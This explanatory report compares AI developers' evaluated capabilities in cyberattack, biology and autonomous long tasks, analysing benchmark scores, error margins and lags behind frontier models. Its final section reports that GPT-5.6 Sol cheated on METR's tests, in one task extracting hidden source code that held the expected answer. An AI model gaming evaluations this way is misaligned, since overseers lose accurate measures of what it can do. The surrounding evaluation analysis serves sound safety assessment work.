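The 1.1-point error on ExploitBench probably doesn't account for luck in the choice of flaws. If it did, a model's scores on individual flaws would vary by only about seven points (1.1 × √41), which is very unlikely because the best models can fully exploit some of the flaws and not others. The calculation shows that Mythos Preview was better on these 41 flaws in one piece of software, but it is weaker evidence that the lead would be as large on other software.

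### Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 swap places

The same formula finds a clearer reversal between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a Claude model that Anthropic released to the public.

| Test | Which model leads | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | GPT-5.5 | 22.1 | 5.5 |
| PortBench | GPT-5.5 | 17.3 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.8 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

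Opus 4.8 is ahead at repairing software and far behind on capture-the-flag puzzles, and both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce. The software repair lead, at 2.6 standard errors, is less certain. CAISI's report covers nine tests, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much on one or more of them about 8% of the time.

A similar pattern appeared a year earlier, which makes luck a less likely explanation. When CAISI evaluated models in late 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified (66.7% against 63.0%), but GPT-5 was far ahead on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles (73.5% against 46.9%). The two were level on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications. GPT-5 was released almost three months after Claude Opus 4, which could explain part of its lead.

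Whether Anthropic leads in software while OpenAI leads in cyberattack depends on which software test you choose. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points. PortBench may be fairer than SWE-bench Verified because developers have never seen its problems and so can't train on them, whereas the repairs in SWE-bench Verified are public.

The ranking also depends on which Claude model you choose. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on software repair by 3.8 standard errors, and the two were statistically tied on PortBench and the puzzles. If you compare each company's strongest model, Anthropic led or tied on all four tests. So the reversal is between two products, and anyone planning a halt on training would have to consider everything a company has built. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.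 Comparing only public products would therefore have made Anthropic look much weaker in cyberattack than it was.

### OpenAI after GPT-5.5

OpenAI's next two models are harder to rank against Anthropic's because Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, compared each with the OpenAI model before it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. The two scored within two points of each other on three groups of short tasks, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

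GPT-6 Astra was a much larger step. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's hardest suite, models must break into real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On longer scenarios that require an attack in several stages, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty band.

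Only scores from the same round of testing are comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in its own assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) when Irregular tested it alongside Astra. Its scores on the short tasks fell by four to six points between the two rounds. A comparison of OpenAI's model in one round with a rival's in another could be wrong by at least that much.

OpenAI's own figures have a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, far above the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI combined a model's best progress from five attempts at each flaw, and it suspects that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one case the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on 20 flaws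 that became public after its training data ends, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts had tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both without technical guidance. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two tests used different targets, and OpenAI let as many as 64 copies of the model work together, in one case for 29 hours before the first success.

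None of these comparisons includes a model from Anthropic or Google, so they show how fast OpenAI improved but not whether it took the lead. AISI listed no new comparison of developers' cyber skill on its blog between late July and the end of October 2026.

### How far behind are the open-weight developers?

The institutes measure each lag from the release date of the earlier leading model closest in skill to the one being tested. CAISI estimates skill with item response theory, fitting one scale to all its tests and another to the cyber tests alone. AISI compares success rates on 70 short cyber tasks and progress on its cyber ranges.

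AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models: GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April.

| Model | What the institute tested | Tester | Closest earlier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
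| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | CAISI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber range | AISI | below Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | more than 7 months |

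On CAISI's measures, GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models by two months less in cyberattack than in general capability. This difference is small because leading models came out about two months apart, so matching GLM-5.2 to the next one would erase it. But CAISI's overall scale includes the cyber tests, and without them GLM-5.2's general lag would probably be a little longer and the difference larger.

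PortBench supports the idea that GLM-5.2 was stronger in cyberattack than in software. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, while Opus 4.6, its equal in cyber, scored 60% in CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the cyber range results are evidence against this. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, which put its lag at almost seven months. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long task. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and many short tasks. If the model couldn't sustain the task, the range lag is partly a lag in autonomy.

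There is less evidence on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI gave it 800 points on its overall scale and gave GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solved half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about one time in 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score was 32%, estimated from a subset of the puzzles. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model with a similar overall score, also scored 32%. CAISI's tests therefore don't show that DeepSeek was unusually strong or weak in cyberattack for its overall ability.

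AISI's shorter estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, five months, may only reflect different tests. In issue 465 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark interprets the same AISI results as placing the model between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is better because CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of those tests are private.

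AISI also found that the lag in cyberattack capability was shrinking from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The newer open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one run with Opus 4.6, though that would help little if the model always stalled at the same step.

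### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models as a group. The two institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

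| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws fully exploited, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% and GLM-5.2's zero come from the institutes' charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so scores for the same model on the same test can differ by a few points between reports.

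Kimi K3 earned almost a third of the available credit on ExploitBench but fully exploited none of the 41 flaws. Its true rate of full exploits is probably below one in 14, because a model with that rate would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty. The leaders' rate is about one in two. A threshold based on complete attacks would put Kimi K3 much further from danger than one based on the average score.

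Results on the range were more mixed. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, a model from February, completed with the same token limit. By that comparison, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had found for other open-weight models.

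Kimi K3 looked much stronger on general tests than on cyber tests. Moonshot reported that it beat every model in its comparison except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best models there from Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark agrees that it typically matched or trailed those two, but suspects that Moonshot had tuned it to popular benchmarks. The general scores came from the developer and the cyber scores from governments, and DeepSeek's case shows how much that difference can matter. Some of the gap between Kimi K3's general and cyber skill may therefore come from inflated general scores. The Decoder suggests that the gap arose because Kimi K3 learned from the outputs of Claude models, which rarely include attack work.

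### How long does a lead last?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skill, according to Axios. OpenAI released one within a few weeks, judging by results on AISI's puzzles and its main range. In February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had also done about equally well on AISI's short tasks.

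A lead of a few weeks is almost invisible in these tests. AISI estimated in February that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that is t months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(t / 4.7)

A developer three weeks behind another can complete tasks about 10% shorter, a difference no test here could detect. At four months, the task lengths differ by a factor of 1.8, and at seven months by a factor of 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, and if progress has become faster, the same difference in skill now takes fewer months to make up.

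Anthropic's lead in exploit development lasted longer. In July, three months after Mythos Preview was announced, CAISI still found it far ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol probably didn't close the gap if it was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, as Irregular found on other tests. Astra may have closed it in September, after five months, but Anthropic had built newer models by then and nobody has published results from a common test.

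The open-weight developers took about three months to match Mythos Preview's first achievement, if completing The Last Ones once in ten attempts counts as a match. By late July they had not matched the American leaders on complete attacks in ExploitBench, so Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months could still turn out right on that measure.

Leads this short are a problem for anyone who has to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, because confirmation can take as long as the lead lasts. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed the Critical classification 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's lead on the puzzles in April lasted about as long.

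## Which developers lead in biology?

Published comparisons of developers are scarcer in biology than in cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from many companies, but its published biology and chemistry results cover only the best model at each date, whoever made it. The most useful comparisons come from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Massachusetts that gives the same tests to many companies' models. By June 2026, OpenAI's models scored highest on most of SecureBio's question tests, but Anthropic's models refused so many questions that their position is unclear. Chinese open-weight models had nearly caught up on some tests and were well behind on others. No developer clearly ranks ahead of another in biology but behind it in cyberattack.

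### SecureBio's question tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures practical knowledge of virus lab work, especially working out why an experiment failed. The version SecureBio used in April 2026 has 322 questions, many with images, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. A blind guess succeeds about one time in 15 with four statements and one time in a thousand with ten. Virologists scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

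SecureBio has three other tests, all text-only. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on the viruses that specialists consider most open to misuse. World-Class Biology requires free-form answers to questions that only a handful of experts could answer.

The table below gives SecureBio's scores for two OpenAI models. The GPT-5.5 figures are from a pre-release version in April 2026, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, compared 13 open-weight models in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, and the last column gives the best score among them. All figures are percentages.

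| Test | Typical expert | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, full test | not given | 52.0 ± 0.3 | about 54 | not run |
| Virology, text only | 21 | not given | not given | GLM-5.2, 56.4 |
| Molecular biology | below 33 | 56.2 ± 0.5 | about 60 | Kimi K3, 59.3 |
| Human pathogens | below 31 | 64.7 ± 0.2 | not given | Beam, 61.0 |
| World-Class Biology | below 14 | 53.2 ± 0.6 | about 68 | Kimi K3, 47.9 |

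GPT-5.5 had the highest VCT score of any model SecureBio had tested by April. It also beat every specialist who took the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol then set new highs on every test except the one on human pathogens.

SecureBio's error margins are small because it ran each test at least ten times and averaged the results. They describe how much a model's score changes when it answers the same questions again. They don't cover luck in the choice of questions, which for a score of 52% on 322 questions adds an error of up to

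√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) = 2.8 points

GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of about two points on VCT is therefore probably a real improvement on these questions, but it is weak evidence of better virology in general. The gain on World-Class Biology is more convincing. SecureBio puts it at about nine points, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, but SecureBio's April report gave 53.2%. The April test used a pre-release version, and the two reports may also have treated tools or refusals differently, so a six-point difference between SecureBio reports may not reflect a difference between models.

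### How refusals change the ranking

A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may or may not know the answer, so SecureBio often scores only the questions a model answers. By that measure, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, beat GPT-5.5 on both molecular biology and human pathogens. But Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the molecular biology questions and over 90% of the pathogen questions.

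A model's score on only the questions it answered is a poor guide to how it would score on the whole test. If a model answers 40% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, its score with no refusals could be anywhere from 24% to 84%. The questions it answered may also have been easier than the ones it refused.

Refusals can even change the ranking of models from the same company. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, four points above GPT-5.5, but it refused about 16% of the test. If its refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 scores about 48%, which is below GPT-5.5's score whether or not the 5% of questions that GPT-5.5 refused are also counted as wrong.

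Part of OpenAI's lead may come from having given SecureBio better access. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safeguards, but any models it reached only through a company's ordinary service would still have had their filters on. It discloses which versions of a model it could use. It also accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of an assessment.

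### Agent tasks in biology

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do biological work on a computer as well as answer questions about it. In the first of its three tasks, a model designs pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join. The second concerns the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and the third requires a program for a laboratory robot. Eight models from five developers made ten attempts at each task, with partial credit. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or similar experience, and at least two years of programming, had up to five hours per task. The table gives percentages for one recent model from each developer.

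| Test-taker | DNA design | Screening | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 ± 3 | 78 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 ± 0, over half refused | refused | 90 ± 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91 ± 2 | refused | 73 ± 12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76 ± 2 | 57 ± 2 | 57 ± 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 73 ± 11 |
| Experts | 33 ± 12 | 22 ± 7 | 20 ± 9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the three American models with a complete set of results. Its lead over Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, is about five standard errors on DNA design and seven on screening, far more than chance would produce. Its three-point lead over GPT-5.4 on DNA design is less than one standard error, and its lead on the robot task is about 2.2 standard errors. These results are good evidence that the American developers were ahead of the Chinese ones on DNA design in early 2026, but poor evidence for any ranking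 among the Americans.

A model's refusal to do a task does not show that its developer lacks the capability. OpenAI gave SecureBio two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one meant for release and one without trained refusals. The release version refused the screening task outright, while the other scored higher on it than any model SecureBio had tested before.

Liu and colleagues caution that a model can do most of this work by writing code. A company strong in software will therefore tend to do well on these tasks, which may partly measure the same skill as the cyber tests. The experts' scores probably understate what biologists can do, since specialists would normally use dedicated design tools instead of writing a program.

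The only published comparison that includes xAI also uses agent tasks. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company LatchBio tested whether models could carry out the analysis that public-health agencies use to track outbreaks. xAI's Grok 4.6 succeeded 53.5% of the time, behind Anthropic's Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore ranked ahead of OpenAI, the reverse of their order on SecureBio's question tests. But xAI does not report its rivals' scores or any error margins, and it does not say whether refusals lowered any of the results.

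### Chinese and open-weight models

The *Beam Model Technical Report* ran 13 models on the same tests under the same settings, three times each. Five models from five different companies (Beam, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max) scored between 60% and 61% on human pathogens. That test has 100 questions, so these differences are too small to rank the five models.

The models' scores were further apart on the general biology tests. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on molecular biology, 10.8 points above Beam, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. On World-Class Biology it led Beam by ten points, or about 1.4 standard errors. Beam was slightly ahead on the two tests of pathogen knowledge, so a lead in general biology doesn't guarantee a lead in the part of the subject that matters most for misuse.

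The gap between the open-weight models and OpenAI's depends on the test. On molecular biology, Kimi K3 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. On World-Class Biology, it was 20 points behind, or about three standard errors. Some of that gap may come from differences in marking, because Reflection and SecureBio ran their tests separately and Reflection had three open-weight models grade the free-form answers. Marking differences would not affect the molecular biology result, because those questions were multiple-choice.

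Reflection ran SecureBio's tests itself and makes one of the models, Beam, but the results don't especially favor Beam, which came eighth of 13 on two of the four question tests. A more serious problem is that refusals counted as wrong answers on three of the four. In a separate test of refusals, Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer refused 77% of the high-risk requests, while most of the other models refused 36% or less. If Muse Glimmer also refused some of the knowledge questions, its scores would understate what it knows. A low score on pathogens could also mean that the developer removed hazardous biology from the model's training data.

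Reflection also paid for a small uplift trial. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work on a dangerous virus, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points, and the other nine averaged 1.1. The trial is therefore not evidence of a difference between the two models.

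### What the developers' own reports leave out

Companies publish biology results with most new models, but these results often can't be compared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against a list of details readers need to interpret a result. OpenAI's report on o3 wholly or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for its own long-form questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Companies also used different variants of VCT.

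Some scores from 2026 still weren't directly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on VCT and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54%, but GLM-5.2 answered only the 107 questions without images. In the DNA design task, Liu and colleagues gave partial credit, while Reflection gave credit only for a fully correct answer.

Comparable 2026 scores are missing for several important developers. SecureBio's accounts of the two OpenAI models include no scores for Meta, xAI or Anthropic's Mythos models, which were the strongest in cyberattack in the British and American tests. ABC-Bench also leaves out Meta and xAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, but its VCT score appears only as a rank among experts. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard that covers nine companies with identical settings and combines the scores into a single index, built like Epoch AI's. The dashboard is the best place to look for the missing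 scores, though SecureBio did not name a leader when announcing it.

Developers are harder to compare in chemistry than in biology. Most of the chemistry scores available across different companies' models come from the four-choice WMDP questions. The UK AI Security Institute has a harder set of open-ended chemistry questions, but it doesn't publish a ranking. Models' results on that set were catching up with their biology results in 2025.

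### Why saturated tests hide differences

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined three question tests and found all but VCT largely saturated, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum that there was little room for their scores to differ.

The item response formula shows how the difficulty of a test's questions affects whether it can distinguish two models. Take two models whose abilities differ by one unit, and a test of 200 questions with a discrimination of 1. If the difficulty of the questions is halfway between the two abilities, the models score about 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points, or roughly five standard errors. If the questions are four units easier, the models score about 99% and 97%. The same difference in ability now produces a gap of less than two points, or about 1.3 standard errors, which is too small to tell which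 model is better.

VCT is harder than most tests, but it is becoming less useful for telling models apart. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which tracked 27 models on eight tests, found that the best score on the text-only VCT questions had more than quadrupled in three years. OpenAI's o3 already performed twice as well as the virologists. Once several models beat every specialist, comparing them with specialists no longer shows which model is best. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* describes measuring models that know more than all human experts as one of the field's most pressing problems.

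Models may also get similar scores well below 100%. The models from five companies that scored 60% or 61% on human pathogens probably share much of their knowledge, because much of it comes from the same published literature. The remaining questions may depend on practical experience that nobody has written down, or some of the official answers may be wrong. Either would limit scores and could hide a developer's real advantage.

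### Is the order different from cyberattack?

OpenAI and Anthropic seem the most likely pair to rank in opposite orders on biology and cyberattack. OpenAI leads on biology questions, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than ten standard errors at developing exploits, though the two were level on short puzzles. But neither SecureBio report gives a score for Mythos Preview, and other Claude models refused too often to be ranked.

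For GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 there are scores in both domains. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 ahead in cyberattack, both at developing exploits and on the main cyber range. In virology the order was the other way round, with GLM-5.2 at 56.4% and Kimi K3 at 50.5%. The test has only 107 questions, so the gap of 5.9 points has a standard error of up to

√(0.564 × 0.436 / 107 + 0.505 × 0.495 / 107) = 6.8 points

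GLM-5.2's lead is less than one standard error. It would have to be about 13 points to be clear evidence of a reversal, although a question-by-question comparison might detect a smaller difference. Kimi K3 led by at least seven points on molecular biology, so GLM-5.2's advantage does not extend to biology as a whole.

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GLM-5.2 in both cyberattack and biology. UK AISI measured a longer lag for DeepSeek in cyberattack, and DeepSeek scored about four points lower on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Google's positions in the two fields can't be compared, because the published British and American cyber comparisons included no results for its models.

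### The laboratory trial

Scores on biology questions matter for safety only if a higher score means more help for someone trying to do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this link in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks, from measuring liquids to growing cells and producing a laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

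Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. This is no evidence of a benefit, but so few people finished that it isn't good evidence against one either. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

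Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

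The participants had models that scored far above specialists on written questions. The UK AI Security Institute had found models up to 90% better than experts at advising on failed experiments. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. Some participants also didn't know what to ask, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Experienced scientists would probably get more from a high-scoring model, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. SecureBio's main concern about GPT-5.5 was likewise that it helps experts plan, so its question scores may be a better guide to that danger than to what a novice could do.

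The trial can't rank developers, because participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A trial that did rank them would have to be enormous. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with one company's model and 7% with another's, a ratio of 1.4. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)²

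or about 2,200 people. Comparing five developers this way would take 11,000 participants, and the models would be out of date before the trial ended. Question tests will remain the practical way to compare developers in biology, even though a five-point lead on one of them has no known equivalent in what a person could do with the model.

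## Which developers lead in autonomy?

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models complete long tasks, has given the same tests to models from most of the leading developers. Nobody has done this in biology. The leading developer on METR's tests changed several times between July 2025 and February 2026, when Anthropic took the lead. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either behind or far ahead, depending on how METR counted the tasks on which the model cheated. The tests are mostly software tasks, and the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish on automating their own research measure different things.

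### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

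P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would finish an eight-hour task about one time in four. With a curve this shallow, a modest difference in success produces a large difference in horizon. A model that succeeds 64% of the time on tasks that another completes half the time has a horizon twice as long.

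A horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The tasks also have clearer goals than most jobs, and a program can check the results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length. A developer that leads on METR's main tests therefore leads in self-contained software work but may not lead in other long tasks.

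### Results by developer

METR changed the test twice in early 2026. In January it introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 to 12 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. Comparing one model's old figure with another's new one can therefore create a lead that doesn't exist.

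The table below gives 2025 results on the original tasks. METR is the source for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Aigazine for Claude Opus 4.5, and the LessWrong thread for the rest.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | about 1 h 20 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | June 2025 | 39 min |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
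| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | over 4 h |

Many of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 minutes to almost six hours, which includes every other horizon in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The next table uses only figures from after the March correction. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports the first three, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports the Mythos Preview figure.

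| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 3 h |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 h (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 16 h |

GPT-5.2 led until Opus 4.6 doubled its horizon two months later. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so two months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of 1.4. That leaves Anthropic with an advantage of about 1.4 times that its later release date doesn't explain. Even this lead is uncertain, because the interval for Opus 4.6 includes six hours. Opus 4.6 also solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR doesn't have enough tasks that it fails to tell how much longer its horizon might be. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are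 unreliable with the current tasks.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is fairer because they were released on the same day. Before the correction, Opus 4.6's figure was 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, and GPT-5.3-Codex's was about 6.5 hours, according to Aigazine. Anthropic was again ahead by about a factor of two, and the lower figure was again just inside the interval for the higher one.

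The estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-ran the analysis and found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a serious problem for setting a threshold in hours. It matters much less for ranking developers, because METR uses the same human times for every model, so an error would shift all the horizons together.

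METR has much less data on other developers. It tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot during 2025, but its log lists no Chinese model after Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, added that November. The log lists only Grok 4 from xAI and nothing from Meta. METR warns that its reporting is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models with no published time horizon.

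### How GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating decides the leader

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

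| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | Anthropic |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | OpenAI |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | none given | OpenAI |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, on that method, Sol was about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at the recent pace. No gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in METR's other results is nearly that large.

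All three methods have a weakness. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the horizon too short, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with software work that it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong, which is why the interval is so wide.

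METR considers none of the three measurements robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. That makes 270 hours implausible but doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead.

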